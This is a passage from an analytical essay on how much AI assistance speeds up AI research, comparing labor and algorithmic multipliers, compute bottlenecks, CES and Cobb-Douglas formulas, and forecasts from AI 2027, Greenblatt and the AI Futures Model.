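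The multiplier can depend on which skill is measured. Suppose that a project with AI improves its model's coding in one month as much as it would have in six months without AI, but improves the model's judgment about experiments only as much as it would have in two. The multiplier is 6 for coding and 2 for judgment. One version of Kokotajlo and Lifland's question is how much faster "AI R&D capabilities" would improve, which narrows the choice of skills but doesn't specify how much weight to give each one.

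In its August 2026 update, AI Futures Project acknowledges a similar problem with effective compute. Whether a new algorithm needs half the compute to train an equally capable model depends on the chosen measure of capability. The group adds that treating training compute as a single number that determines capability seems "increasingly fraught".

Algorithmic gains can also be measured at either old or new levels of capability. Tom Davidson, who published a model of AI takeoff in 2023, mainly uses the first method, asking, for example, how much less compute 2025 algorithms need to match a 2015 model. Kokotajlo and Lifland call the alternative measuring "up", which asks how much more compute 2015 algorithms would need to match a 2025 model. The answer could be far larger, or no amount of compute might be enough. By their analogy, Magnus Carlsen could study chess for billions of years and still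 not be as good as the top chess engines. A much milder example is the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, which is greater in larger training runs.

This choice of scale may not matter much for the multiplier. If AI only makes a project's discoveries come sooner, without changing them or their order, the projects with and without AI pass through the same points, so N is the same on any scale. The scale affects N when the projects make different discoveries.

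It matters more for forecasts of how the multiplier will grow. Kokotajlo and Lifland use a parameter r, the number of times the value of AI research labor doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If r is above 1, AI-driven progress gets faster over time even without more compute. Their implied median for r is 4. In 2022, Davidson's best guess was 2, and he had lowered it to 1.2 by the time AI 2027 came out.

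Kokotajlo and Lifland say the disagreement comes mainly from intuitions about how to count jumps to new capabilities. Davidson doubles his estimate to allow for these jumps, but Kokotajlo and Lifland think this is not enough. They may be right, but gains measured "up" are harder to observe, so there is little evidence for a value as high as 4.

### What researchers said in late 2024 and early 2025

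Between November 2024 and March 2025, five current and former researchers at frontier AI companies estimated for AI 2027 how much AI was speeding up algorithmic progress. The question was about the whole company, not the respondent's own work. Their estimates were 1.05–1.1x, 1.15x, 1.2x, 1.3x and 2x. Most of the answers came in November 2024. The lowest was the most recent, and it came from someone who no longer worked at the frontier.

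Lifland thought these numbers were probably too high. Judging by their answers to other questions, at least two respondents had not understood the difference between a speedup of labor and a speedup of progress. He said he would have adjusted the results less if people had explained how they got from one to the other. He also expected researchers outside the frontier companies to report larger speedups, because their work generally uses less compute and more often starts from scratch.

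*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) gives an example in which a 50% increase in researchers' productivity speeds up algorithmic progress by only 15% because of compute bottlenecks. Nikola Jurkovic guessed that the chatbots and coding assistants of 2022–2024 made algorithmic progress 3–30% faster, a range that includes all of the survey answers except the 2x.

He also guessed that progress would be 5–60% faster than in 2024 once AI did about as well as the best people on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks. This guess uses a different baseline, because AI was already contributing to progress in 2024. If AI sped up progress by 15% in 2024 and later systems make it 30% faster than the 2024 pace, the total speedup is about 50%.

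The AI 2027 materials use three baseline years. The survey asked for a comparison with no AI made after 2022. By Lifland's account, the numbers in the scenario's side panel are relative to a baseline with no AI made after 2023, and the takeoff supplement excludes only AI made after 2024. Lifland called this confusing. The choice of baseline matters little for a multiplier of 25 but can matter a lot for one close to 1. If AI from 2023 and 2024 made progress 1.1 times as fast, a speedup of 1.2x on the survey's baseline would be only 1.09x on the supplement's.

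One reader argued that most people would take the side panel to mean a speedup over no AI. Lifland doubted that many people were confused in a way that mattered, and he preferred a recent baseline because it makes comparisons easier.

The side panel listed multipliers of 1.05x for December 2024, 1.13x for April 2025 and 1.30x for December 2025. The first figure is well below the survey's median of 1.2x. Lifland said the authors had probably estimated it mostly independently of the survey. He thought the gap was reasonable given the later baseline, the respondents' likely confusion and the authors' own views, but added that the authors had not spent much time on these early numbers.

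The same reader thought the true figure for spring 2025 was closer to 2x, partly because METR's time horizon, a measure of the length of tasks AI can complete, had started to double about every four months instead of every seven. Lifland thought the switch to reasoning models was the main cause, and the reader came to find this explanation more likely. A faster trend is weak evidence for a high multiplier when people have just found a new way to train models, since they might have found it just as soon without AI.

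### From progress multiplier to uplift

The group behind AI 2027 now calls the multiplier "AI software R&D uplift". On AXRP, Lifland defines it as how much faster a company is "instantaneously" going at software R&D because of its AIs. "Instantaneously" matters because in the AI 2027 timelines model, a 2x uplift doubled the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency for as long as the uplift lasted. In Lifland's extreme example, an AI with an uplift of a million would be a million times as fast as people but would still make very little progress if algorithms were already almost as good as they can ever be.

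The newer AI Futures Model takes this into account. In Lifland's description, research effort is roughly the number of experiments a company runs, adjusted for how good they are. Effort accumulates into a research stock, and each tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency requires the stock to grow by the same factor. It follows that

growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ∝ current research effort / research stock

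An uplift of 2x doubles research effort, which doubles the growth rate at first. But the research stock then accumulates faster, so if the uplift stays at 2x, the growth rate gradually falls back towards what it would have been without AI. The company keeps its lead in algorithmic efficiency, and the uplift is still 2x because it compares the company with people who have the same research stock.

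AI Futures Project also changed its milestones. Its main coding milestone is now the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace a company's entire coding staff. Brought back to the present day and given 5% of the company's compute, it would be as productive as the human coders are without AI. It doesn't need to match a workforce 30 times as large and 30 times as fast. Using present-day staff as the standard also avoids projecting the size of a future workforce.

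AI Futures Project has also lowered its estimates of uplift before full coding automation. The AI 2027 timelines model interpolated uplift on a logarithmic scale, so an AI halfway to superhuman coder, in orders of magnitude of effective compute, had an uplift of about 2.3x, which is halfway between 1.05x and 5x on that scale. The newer model gives much lower values at intermediate points. The group attributes about half of the difference to a bug in the old model and the other half to the old model's more optimistic interpolation method.

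In August 2026, AI Futures Project reported that it had also lowered its estimate of what uplift had been when the AI 2027 scenario began. The group judges that overall AI progress has been about 70–90% as fast as in the scenario, but uplift is much further behind than the other measures, partly because of this revision. It now estimates the uplift from public models and from companies' internal models separately, instead of comparing a single estimate with both of the scenario's figures. It has also stopped assuming that progress is now only as fast as it would be without AI, because it thinks AI has begun to make a noticeable difference.

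Some of the group's recent estimates of "uplift" are for coding rather than for the algorithmic multiplier. Kokotajlo's 2x estimate for August 2026 covers only coding. The AI Futures Model's median estimate for the start of 2026 was that AI was as useful to a company as having 1.6 times as many software engineers, which is a parallel multiplier. Kokotajlo says the model's serial coding multiplier is roughly the square root of the parallel one, so 1.6x parallel is about 1.3x serial. If AI helped only with coding, the algorithmic multiplier would be lower than 1.3x.

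## How much faster algorithms improve when researchers work faster

Algorithmic progress speeds up by less than researchers do, because researchers also need to run experiments, which take compute. If a company's researchers produced ideas and code four times as fast, its chips would still train test models at the same rate. The researchers would have a quarter as much compute for each idea, so they would have to run smaller experiments, choose them more carefully or wait.

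AI assistance uses some of the company's compute instead of supplying what is missing. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference (running AI models that write code for its staff) had grown 100-fold in six months. They think spending on such inference was probably still low compared with spending on staff and experiments.

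### A formula with two inputs

Greenblatt gives a simple conversion in an appendix to his Redwood Research essay on Mythos. He assumes that if a company's staff worked X times as fast and had X times the experiment compute, algorithms would improve X times as fast, because the whole company would be running X times as fast.

Suppose also that each input has a fixed exponent, as in the Cobb-Douglas formula that Kwa uses for code and other work:

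rate of algorithmic progress ∝ (serial labor)^a × (experiment compute)^b

Multiplying both inputs by X multiplies the rate by X^(a+b). By the premise this must equal X, so a + b = 1. The premise doesn't settle how to divide the 1 between labor and compute. Greenblatt's best guess is 0.55 for labor and 0.45 for compute. If compute stays the same, then

algorithmic multiplier = (labor multiplier)^0.55

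A labor multiplier of 4 speeds up algorithmic progress by 4^0.55, or about 2.1x. Greenblatt also considers labor exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, which would give 1.5x and 2.6x.

| Labor multiplier | Exponent 0.3 | Exponent 0.55 | Exponent 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.55x (Greenblatt's April estimate) | 1.14x | 1.27x | 1.36x |
| 2.5x (Kwa's estimate) | 1.32x | 1.66x | 1.90x |
| 4x | 1.52x | 2.14x | 2.64x |
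| 30x | 2.8x | 6.5x | 10.8x |

To double the rate of algorithmic progress, a company would need a labor multiplier of about 3.5 at Greenblatt's preferred exponent, but about 10 if the exponent is 0.3. (AI progress as a whole speeds up less than this, because part of it comes from larger training runs.)

The formula describes progress at one moment and doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find. It also treats ten times as many chips as equivalent to chips ten times as fast, although a company can't always finish an experiment in a tenth of the time by spreading it over more chips. Greenblatt doubts that this matters much in practice. He would use the formula only for increases of less than about 30x, since the relationship could be quite different beyond that.

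The second term falls if AI agents use chips that would otherwise run experiments. If a company gave a fifth of its experiment compute to its agents, its progress would be multiplied by 0.8^0.45, or 0.90, so a labor multiplier of 4 would still speed up progress by 1.9x, instead of 2.1x.

Companies' spending provides a check on the exponents. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company minimizes its costs, each input's share of spending equals its exponent, because the company shifts money between salaries and compute until an extra dollar buys the same progress from either. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, which would imply a labor exponent of about one third. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's essay *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* also uses a compute exponent of about two thirds. With a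 labor exponent of one third, 4x labor would give only 1.6x algorithmic progress.

However, salaries buy more people, not faster people. Under the parallelization penalty, 1% more staff is worth only about p% more serial speed. If a company spends twice as much on compute as on staff, then a × p = b/2, and because a + b = 1,

a = 1 / (1 + 2p)

This gives a serial labor exponent of 0.42 for a mild penalty (p = 0.7) and 0.56 for a harsh one (p = 0.4). The spending figures are therefore compatible with Greenblatt's 0.55 only if adding researchers is a poor substitute for making them work faster.

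### How AI 2027 gets from 100x to 5x

AI 2027's multiplier of 5 for the superhuman coder comes from a similar conversion, though Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated separate savings instead of using a formula. Given how fast and numerous the copies of this AI are, Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that coding as a whole becomes about 100 times as fast. People still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to try next, so research as a whole speeds up much less. (Amdahl's law expresses the same limit for a job in which only some tasks get faster.)

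Once coding takes almost no time, most of the remaining gains come from using the same compute better. Today, a company might give its most valuable project 20% of its compute. Kokotajlo and Lifland think that giving the project all of the compute would make it only about 1.5 times as fast, because the chips would be mostly idle while the team wrote code. With nearly instant coding, the team could launch a new experiment soon after the last one finished, and the project could go about five times as fast.

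| Effect of the superhuman coder | Estimated factor |
|---|---|
| Moving compute to the most urgent project | 1.5–3x |
| Running smaller experiments, or research that needs less compute | 1.2–2x |
| Wasting less compute, by catching bugs and stopping experiments early | 1.2–2x |
| Running experiments that test more things at once | 1.1–1.5x |
| Blind spots shared by identical copies | 0.8–1x |

Multiplying the geometric midpoints of these ranges gives about 5.8x, which matches Kokotajlo and Lifland's simulation. Its 90% interval is 3.4x to 10x, and they say their real uncertainty is wider. They lower the forecast to 5x after considering what the list leaves out. A superhuman coder would also help somewhat in choosing experiments, which suggests a higher number. But extending the list to the superhuman AI researcher gave 417x, which they thought was too high.

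Other evidence also suggests that lists like this overestimate the speedup. Kokotajlo and Lifland cite a survey in which five current or former employees of frontier companies considered having 30 copies of every colleague, each working 30 times as fast. On average, the employees expected AI progress to be about five times as fast, but their separate estimates for individual benefits multiplied to about 14x. The benefits probably overlap, since a company can't save compute by shrinking an experiment it has already decided to skip. If coding is half of the job, 100x faster coding gives 10x serial labor under Kwa's formula, and that gives about 3.5x algorithmic progress under Greenblatt's. This is close to the bottom of the simulation's interval, and 5x is probably somewhat high.

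### Thirty times the speed, a thirtieth of the compute

For the superhuman AI researcher, Kokotajlo and Lifland start with a company whose human staff all work 30 times as fast. The staff then have a thirtieth of their usual compute for each hour of work. If having less compute made no difference, algorithms would improve 30 times as fast, so the estimate depends on how much it would slow the staff down.

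The evidence is thin. In a Slack poll, six AI safety researchers estimated how fast their research would go with a tenth of their compute. The median answer was 60% of the current speed, with a range of 20% to 100%. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought research at frontier companies needs more compute than the respondents' work, so they lowered the figure to 40%, which they describe as speculation. From this they extrapolate that a thirtieth of the compute would leave about 22% of the speed. Since 30 × 0.22 is 6.6, they estimate a multiplier of about 7.

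The extrapolation is slightly steeper than a constant exponent would give. If a tenth of the compute leaves 40% of the speed, the compute exponent is about 0.40, because 0.1^0.40 is about 0.40. With the same exponent, a thirtieth of the compute would leave about 26% of the speed, for a multiplier of 7.75. Kokotajlo and Lifland don't give a formula for their lower figure, but it would make sense if compute matters more as it becomes scarcer. The multiplier depends far more on the 40% guess than on this step. With a constant exponent, the poll's median answer would give a multiplier of 14, and its lowest answer would give 2.8.

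Like Greenblatt's formula, this calculation assumes that speeding up staff and compute together speeds up progress by the same factor. In his notation, a 6.6x speedup from staff who work 30 times as fast implies a labor exponent of 0.55, his preferred value. The two estimates aren't independent, however. Greenblatt describes his formula as basically a simplified version of AI Futures Project's model with somewhat different constants.

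Kokotajlo and Lifland make three more adjustments to turn the 7x into a multiplier for the superhuman AI researcher. They multiply by 3 because there are 30 times as many workers, by 2.5 because every worker is as good as the company's best researcher, and by a factor between 0.25 and 0.95 because copies of one AI think alike. The result is 26x, with a 90% interval from 8x to 139x.

### Whether extra labor hits a ceiling

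Under Cobb-Douglas, there is no limit to how much extra labor can speed up research on a fixed supply of compute, though each doubling of labor adds less than a doubling of speed. Many economists would use a more general formula with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

speed = [α × compute^ρ + (1 − α) × labor^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here both inputs are measured relative to their current levels, and α is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ), and ρ is 0 for Cobb-Douglas. Multiplying both inputs by X multiplies speed by X for any value of ρ, so we can't tell from Greenblatt's premise which version is right.

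If ρ is negative, labor and compute are complements. As labor grows, the labor^ρ term shrinks towards zero, and speed approaches a ceiling of α^(1/ρ). With equal weights and ρ = −0.4, the ceiling is 0.5^(−2.5), or 5.7x, so adding more or better researchers couldn't make algorithms improve faster than that without more compute.

| ρ | σ | 4x labor | 30x labor | 1,000x labor | Unlimited labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
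| −1 | 0.5 | 1.6x | 1.9x | 2.0x | 2x |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 1.8x | 3.2x | 4.9x | 5.7x |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 1.9x | 4.1x | 10x | 32x |
| 0 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1 | 2.0x | 5.5x | 32x | No limit |

For a labor multiplier of 4, the choice of ρ makes less difference than the choice of exponent within Greenblatt's range. The choice of ρ matters much more in forecasts of full automation, where labor might grow a thousandfold.

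Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reports that estimates of ρ from elsewhere in the economy range from about −1.2 to −0.15. Epoch AI had used one of these, an elasticity of 0.7 between labor and capital in US manufacturing (a ρ of about −0.4), to argue that complementary inputs could soon stop AI-driven progress from accelerating. The Forethought essay argues that ρ for AI research is most likely between −0.2 and 0. Economists usually estimate ρ from cases where the ratio of labor to capital varies only about twofold, while automated research could raise that ratio by several orders of magnitude. Their estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making workers smarter or faster. Long-run estimates tend to be closer to 0, because companies have time to find new methods that suit whatever input has become abundant.

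The essay also argues that the ceilings are implausibly low because researchers can think of many ways to use abundant labor. This is weaker evidence, since it depends on the same kind of list that produced the 417x figure.

### What AI companies' own data show

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The data contained 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers. Companies should have responded by using far more compute per person if compute and labor are good substitutes, but should have changed the ratio little if they are complements.

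In the simplest version, which treats compute as a single quantity, σ is 2.58, so compute and labor would be such good substitutes that there would be no ceiling. But learning anything about a larger AI model may require a larger experiment, so Whitfill and Wu also counted the experiments a company could run at close to the size of its biggest models. In this version σ is −0.10. Their economic model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labor is useless without more large experiments.

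Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no company-by-company data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third as large as training compute. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong, because it amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed. The assumption also conflicts with the later estimate that OpenAI's experiments used far more compute than its final training runs. The first estimate depends on how compute prices are calculated. With a different method, σ falls to 0.89, which would make compute and labor complements rather than substitutes.

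Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, called these findings inconclusive in September 2026. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) also calls the evidence on compute bottlenecks mixed, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves the role of experiment compute to future research.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies randomly vary their teams' labor and compute. Since this would be expensive, they also suggest varying AI labor instead of human labor, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The survey could help estimate the exponents but would provide little evidence about a ceiling, because managers can't judge their own progress precisely enough. With equal weights, doubling serial labor gives 1.41x under Cobb-Douglas and 1.33x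 when ρ is −1. An experiment would have to change labor by a factor of ten or more to distinguish the two.

### The slow corporations

Greenblatt and Lifland approach this question with their hypothetical companies, which each have the same total compute, equivalent to running 10 million H100s (a type of Nvidia AI chip) for a year.

| Company | Staff | Working time | Quality of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
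| SlowCorp | 800 | One week | Nobody better than today's median |
| NormalCorp | 4,000 | One year | Like a future frontier company |
| AutomatedCorp | 200,000 | 50 years | Everyone world-class |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company with 200,000 AI researchers who each work 50 times as fast as a person, so it does 50 years of work in one calendar year. Greenblatt, the essay's main author, guesses that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's entire progress in at most a tenth of its year. He argues that going from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp should then bring at least a similar gain of 10x, and his best guess is about 20x. Anyone who thinks automation would barely speed up research should either accept that SlowCorp would do nearly as well as NormalCorp or explain why the two steps differ.

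The slowdown and the speedup could differ in size for several reasons. A week is a very short time to get anything started, so SlowCorp may be worse off than you would expect from the numbers. The parallelization penalty may also get harsher as a company grows, which is why Greenblatt makes the increase in staff 50-fold but the decrease only fivefold. Losing the best researchers may hurt more than raising everyone else to their level helps.

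The most important objection is that, of the three companies, only NormalCorp has chosen its mix of staff and compute. A farm that balances land and water would lose most of its wheat if it had a hundredth of the water, but would gain little from a hundred times as much. Similarly, today's companies may have about as much labor as their compute can support.

The CES formula shows how large this asymmetry could be. If we use Greenblatt's allowances for staff numbers and ignore quality, SlowCorp has about 1/150 as much effective labor as NormalCorp, and AutomatedCorp has about 160 times as much. Under Cobb-Douglas with equal exponents, SlowCorp is about 12 times slower than NormalCorp and AutomatedCorp is about 13 times faster. With ρ = −0.4, SlowCorp is 37 times slower but AutomatedCorp is only four times faster.

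Greenblatt replies by imagining aliens who think at one-fiftieth of human speed and whose best researchers are like our median ones. For them, moving up to NormalCorp would be like our move to automated research. If they applied the CES formula with ρ = −0.4 and treated their own company as the baseline, they would predict that NormalCorp could be only about four times as fast as their company. With NormalCorp as the baseline, the same formula gives 37 times. Anyone who thinks returns to labor fall off just above the level of today's companies, rather than somewhere else, therefore needs a specific reason.

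He also points out that the compute available for AI research has grown by more than seven orders of magnitude since 2012, so the balance between labor and compute has already changed enormously. The CES formula is symmetric, so with equal weights and ρ = −0.4, all that compute could have made research at most 5.7 times as fast without more labor. One defense of the ceiling is that progress depends on the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, not on total compute. But Forethought notes that this number has fallen over the past decade, which should have slowed algorithmic progress if such experiments were essential.

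These arguments count strongly against applying a manufacturing estimate of ρ across many orders of magnitude. They don't rule out a milder bottleneck, in which each doubling of labor helps somewhat less than the one before. Greenblatt accepts that returns must eventually fall, once researchers have found the best possible experiments to run.

### Research taste and experiment throughput

The AI Futures Model avoids treating research labor as one thing. As *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains, automating coding lets a company carry out experiments faster, while better research taste makes each experiment more valuable. In the model,

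research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Experiment throughput is a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) combination of serial coding labor and experiment compute, with a median substitution parameter ρ of about −0.155. Better coding therefore helps less and less as compute becomes the bottleneck. With unlimited coding labor, the 90% interval for research speed is 2 to 201 times normal, so the upper limit is very uncertain.

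Taste multiplies the whole result, so it has no such ceiling in this part of the model. If a company learns twice as much from each experiment, its research effort doubles even if compute stays the same. Kokotajlo and Lifland surveyed eight researchers for AI 2027. Their median answer was that a company would do research 6.25 times as fast if everyone were as good as its best employee instead of its median one, with a factor of 3.25 coming from better taste in choosing experiments.

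Labor multipliers could eventually become hard to use. If algorithmic progress would hit a ceiling even with infinitely fast human researchers, an AI with much better research taste than any person might exceed that ceiling. No speedup of human staff would then match the AI, so no labor multiplier could describe its effect, although its algorithmic multiplier would still be finite.

The model may also overstate how much compute limits progress. It leaves out that a company with vast amounts of labor can move into research that needs less compute. Partly for this reason, Lifland adjusts his forecast toward somewhat faster progress after full coding automation.

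### Ideas get harder to find

A constant AI speedup doesn't sustain faster growth in the AI Futures Model, and the same is true in the standard economic model of innovation whenever ideas get harder to find. With research effort R in place of labor alone, algorithmic efficiency A grows at a rate proportional to R^λ / A^β. For growth to stay constant, R^λ has to rise as fast as A^β, which means that

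growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of R

The ratio λ/β is the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues cite research finding that steady growth has required ever more research effort in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. For AI, they assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, which implies a return of about 1.

Suppose that the illustrative laboratory's two doublings a year without AI depend on research effort that also doubles twice a year, and that λ and β are both 1. AI assistance then keeps research effort at twice what it would otherwise be. Algorithmic efficiency at first grows by four doublings a year. As the laboratory uses up the easier ideas, the rate falls to about 2.7 doublings a year after six months and 2.3 after a year, even though the algorithmic multiplier remains 2 throughout. In the long run the rate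 returns to two, and the laboratory stays one doubling, or six months of progress, ahead of where it would have been without AI.

To sustain four doublings a year, the laboratory's research effort would also have to double four times a year. Growth in staff and compute provides two of these doublings, so AI's contribution would have to quadruple every year to provide the other two. With a labor exponent of 0.55, this would require the labor multiplier to grow about twelvefold each year. A company that reported a 4x labor multiplier two years in a row would have no reason to expect permanently faster growth from it.

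However, AI labor can grow quickly because better algorithms let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips. Suppose AI has replaced human researchers, and the number of AI researchers rises in proportion to algorithmic efficiency. With fixed compute, progress accelerates under Cobb-Douglas only if the return to research multiplied by the labor exponent exceeds 1. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites central estimates of the return between 1.2 and 1.9. The product is then 0.66 to 1.05 with a labor exponent of 0.55, and 0.4 to 0.6 with Ho and Whitfill's exponent of about one third.

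By this calculation, progress would probably slow down if the company only gained more AI researchers of the same quality, but it could still accelerate if each generation were also better at research. In the AI Futures Model, the fastest scenarios usually occur when research taste improves faster than new ideas get harder to find, even without more compute or better coding.

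## Speedups of overall AI progress, and Anthropic's doubling threshold

AI that helps with research doesn't by itself make training runs bigger, so if it doubles the rate at which algorithms improve, overall AI progress speeds up by less than 2x.

### The weighted average

Suppose that, without AI help, a company would gain g doublings of effective compute a year from better algorithms and c doublings from more training compute. AI then makes algorithms improve M times as fast but leaves the growth of training compute alone. The company now gains M × g + c doublings a year instead of g + c. Dividing the new rate by the old one gives

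overall multiplier = s × M + (1 − s)

where s = g / (g + c) is the algorithmic share. The illustrative laboratory gets two of its three yearly doublings from algorithms, so its share is two thirds. An algorithmic multiplier of 2 gives it five doublings a year, which is an overall multiplier of 1.67.

Greenblatt uses this formula in the Redwood Research essay on Mythos, also with a share of two thirds. He estimates that if staff work four times as fast, algorithms improve about 2.1 times as fast and overall AI progress is about 1.75 times as fast. His guess for Anthropic in April, a labor multiplier of 1.55, would mean an overall multiplier of only about 1.2. Doubling overall progress would require an algorithmic multiplier of 2.5, which he calculates would take a labor multiplier of about 5.3.

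The formula uses algorithms' share of progress as it would be without AI. A share measured at a company that already uses AI is too high, because AI has sped up algorithmic progress but not compute growth. Suppose that without AI, algorithms would supply one doubling a year and training compute two, and that AI makes algorithms improve four times as fast. The company now gets four doublings from algorithms and two from compute, so the measured share would be two thirds. The formula would then give an overall multiplier of 3, but the true multiplier is 2, since the company gains six doublings a year instead of three. The error is small while multipliers are close to 1, but it grows as AI does more of the research.

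### From an overall speedup back to an algorithmic one

Kokotajlo and Lifland needed the reverse conversion for AI 2027, from a speedup of overall AI progress to a speedup of algorithmic progress alone. One of their estimates for the superhuman AI researcher starts from the survey about having 30 fast copies of every colleague, in which employees expected overall AI progress to be about five times as fast. They doubled this to 10x, reasoning that about half of current progress comes from training compute.

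With equal shares, an overall multiplier m is the average of M and 1, so M is exactly 2m − 1, and doubling m overstates M by one.

| Overall speedup | Doubled | Exact, share of one half | Exact, share of two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1x (no speedup) | 2x | 1x | 1x |
| 1.5x | 3x | 2x | 1.75x |
| 5x | 10x | 9x | 7x |
| 20x | 40x | 39x | 29.5x |

Kokotajlo and Lifland justify the shortcut only for high multipliers, where it works well. They then multiplied by their factor of 2.5 for researcher quality and reported 24x, with a 90% interval from 5x to 112x. Starting from 9x instead of 10x would lower the central estimate by about a tenth, which hardly matters with an interval that wide. But the shortcut would be badly wrong for present-day speedups. If AI made overall progress 1.5 times as fast, the shortcut would imply that algorithms were improving three times as fast, whereas equal shares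 imply twice as fast.

The choice of share matters more for AI 2027 than the shortcut does. With Greenblatt's share of two thirds, the surveyed 5x implies an algorithmic multiplier of 7, and the estimate for the superhuman AI researcher falls to about 17x.

### How large the algorithmic share is

Estimates of yearly algorithmic progress differ, partly because people measure different things. The eight-month halving time that Ho and colleagues found corresponds to 2.8x a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* estimates about 3.5x from METR's time horizons. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that the figure was about 4x.

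The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, published much higher estimates in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). The analysis uses models from 2023 to 2025 that reached some level of capability with less training compute than any earlier model. For each level, it fits a line to estimate how quickly the compute needed has fallen. The median across levels is 16x a year, and an average weighted by judgment is 60x. The author expects about 20x for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

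At the other extreme, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 essay, argues that improvements to the core learning method, excluding the Transformer, have been worth less than 10x since 2018, or about 30% a year. Its author admits to having no experience training language models.

To turn these figures into shares, we also need the growth rate of training compute. Kwa says compute is tripling every year, or about 1.6 doublings a year. The table assumes training compute grows at that rate and uses Greenblatt's labor exponent of 0.55 for the last two columns.

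| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Yearly gain | Algorithmic share | Overall multiplier with 4x labor | Labor multiplier that doubles progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | 1.3x | 19% | 1.2x | 28x |
| Ho and colleagues | 2.8x | 49% | 1.6x | 7.6x |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon* | 3.5x | 53% | 1.6x | 6.8x |
| Amodei | 4x | 56% | 1.6x | 6.5x |
| Anson Ho's best guess | 10x | 68% | 1.8x | 5.2x |
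| MIRI, expectation | 20x | 73% | 1.8x | 4.8x |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60x | 79% | 1.9x | 4.4x |

The same labor multiplier of 4 could therefore speed up overall AI progress by anywhere from 1.2x to 1.9x. Both ends of the table are probably too extreme. The 30% a year leaves out better training data, methods that let models handle long inputs, and the training that produces reasoning models, all of which researchers work on. The essay's own example suggests a higher figure. Seven years after OpenAI trained GPT-2, the small open project nanochat matched it at about 1/600 of the cost. The author attributes roughly 6x of this reduction to cheaper hardware, 5x to better learning methods, 2.5x to optimizations for particular hardware and 8x to better data. Excluding cheaper hardware, the improvement is a factor of 100 in seven years, or 1.9x a year, which gives a share of about 37%.

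MIRI's figures are for catch-up progress, meaning how fast it gets cheaper to match an existing model. Distillation can speed this up without improving the best models. The overall multiplier depends on the share at the frontier, where progress may be much slower than 60x a year.

A share between one half and three quarters seems most reasonable, which gives an overall multiplier between about 1.6x and 1.9x for 4x labor. Greenblatt's two thirds lies in the middle, and if compute triples every year, it implies that algorithms would improve about ninefold a year without AI help. Faster compute growth would lower the share. If training compute grew 5x a year instead of 3x, Ho's best guess of 10x for algorithms would give a share of 59% instead of 68%.

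### Whether algorithms and compute can be separated

*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) gives evidence that algorithmic progress depends on training compute, whereas the weighted average treats the two as independent. Josephson and his colleagues reviewed published families of language models, then tested several inventions on a scaled-down version of GPT-2. Some inventions helped at that size, and three of them together reduced the compute needed by about 3.5x. But the largest gains in the literature, such as the 10–50x from the Transformer, appear only in large models. Josephson estimates that inventions whose gains depend on scale account for perhaps 99% of the total historical gain.

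One of his examples is multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a Transformer needs. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mainly on small models, where memory wasn't much of a problem, so it looked unimportant. It became valuable once models grew. A company with better algorithms but no larger training runs would have gained little from it.

Tom Davidson replies that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though few companies can afford experiments at the largest scale. Josephson accepts this as a fair point but suspects Davidson overlooks how much bigger "small" experiments have become. The leading companies now run them on dozens or hundreds of advanced chips. Josephson's own tests used a model of only 165 million parameters and measured only how well it predicted text, so they provide little evidence about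 the later stages of training, where much recent progress has come from.

Scale also affects how to measure the algorithmic share of progress. In the weighted average, gains from running old inventions such as the Transformer on bigger machines should count toward compute, because faster researchers could not have sped them up. If the measured share is one half but a third of that comes from such gains, the relevant share is one third, and 4x labor speeds up overall progress by 1.4x instead of 1.6x.

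*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives an example of how a gain could be counted twice. A company uses its chips at 60% of their theoretical speed. It buys more chips, but the larger cluster is harder to coordinate, so the figure drops to 40%. Engineers then bring it back to 60%. If the company records this as a 1.5x algorithmic improvement, and someone else multiplies that by the growth in its number of chips, the same gain is counted twice. The author suspects that Amodei's 4x includes some gains like this, though this is a guess about how Amodei calculated that number.

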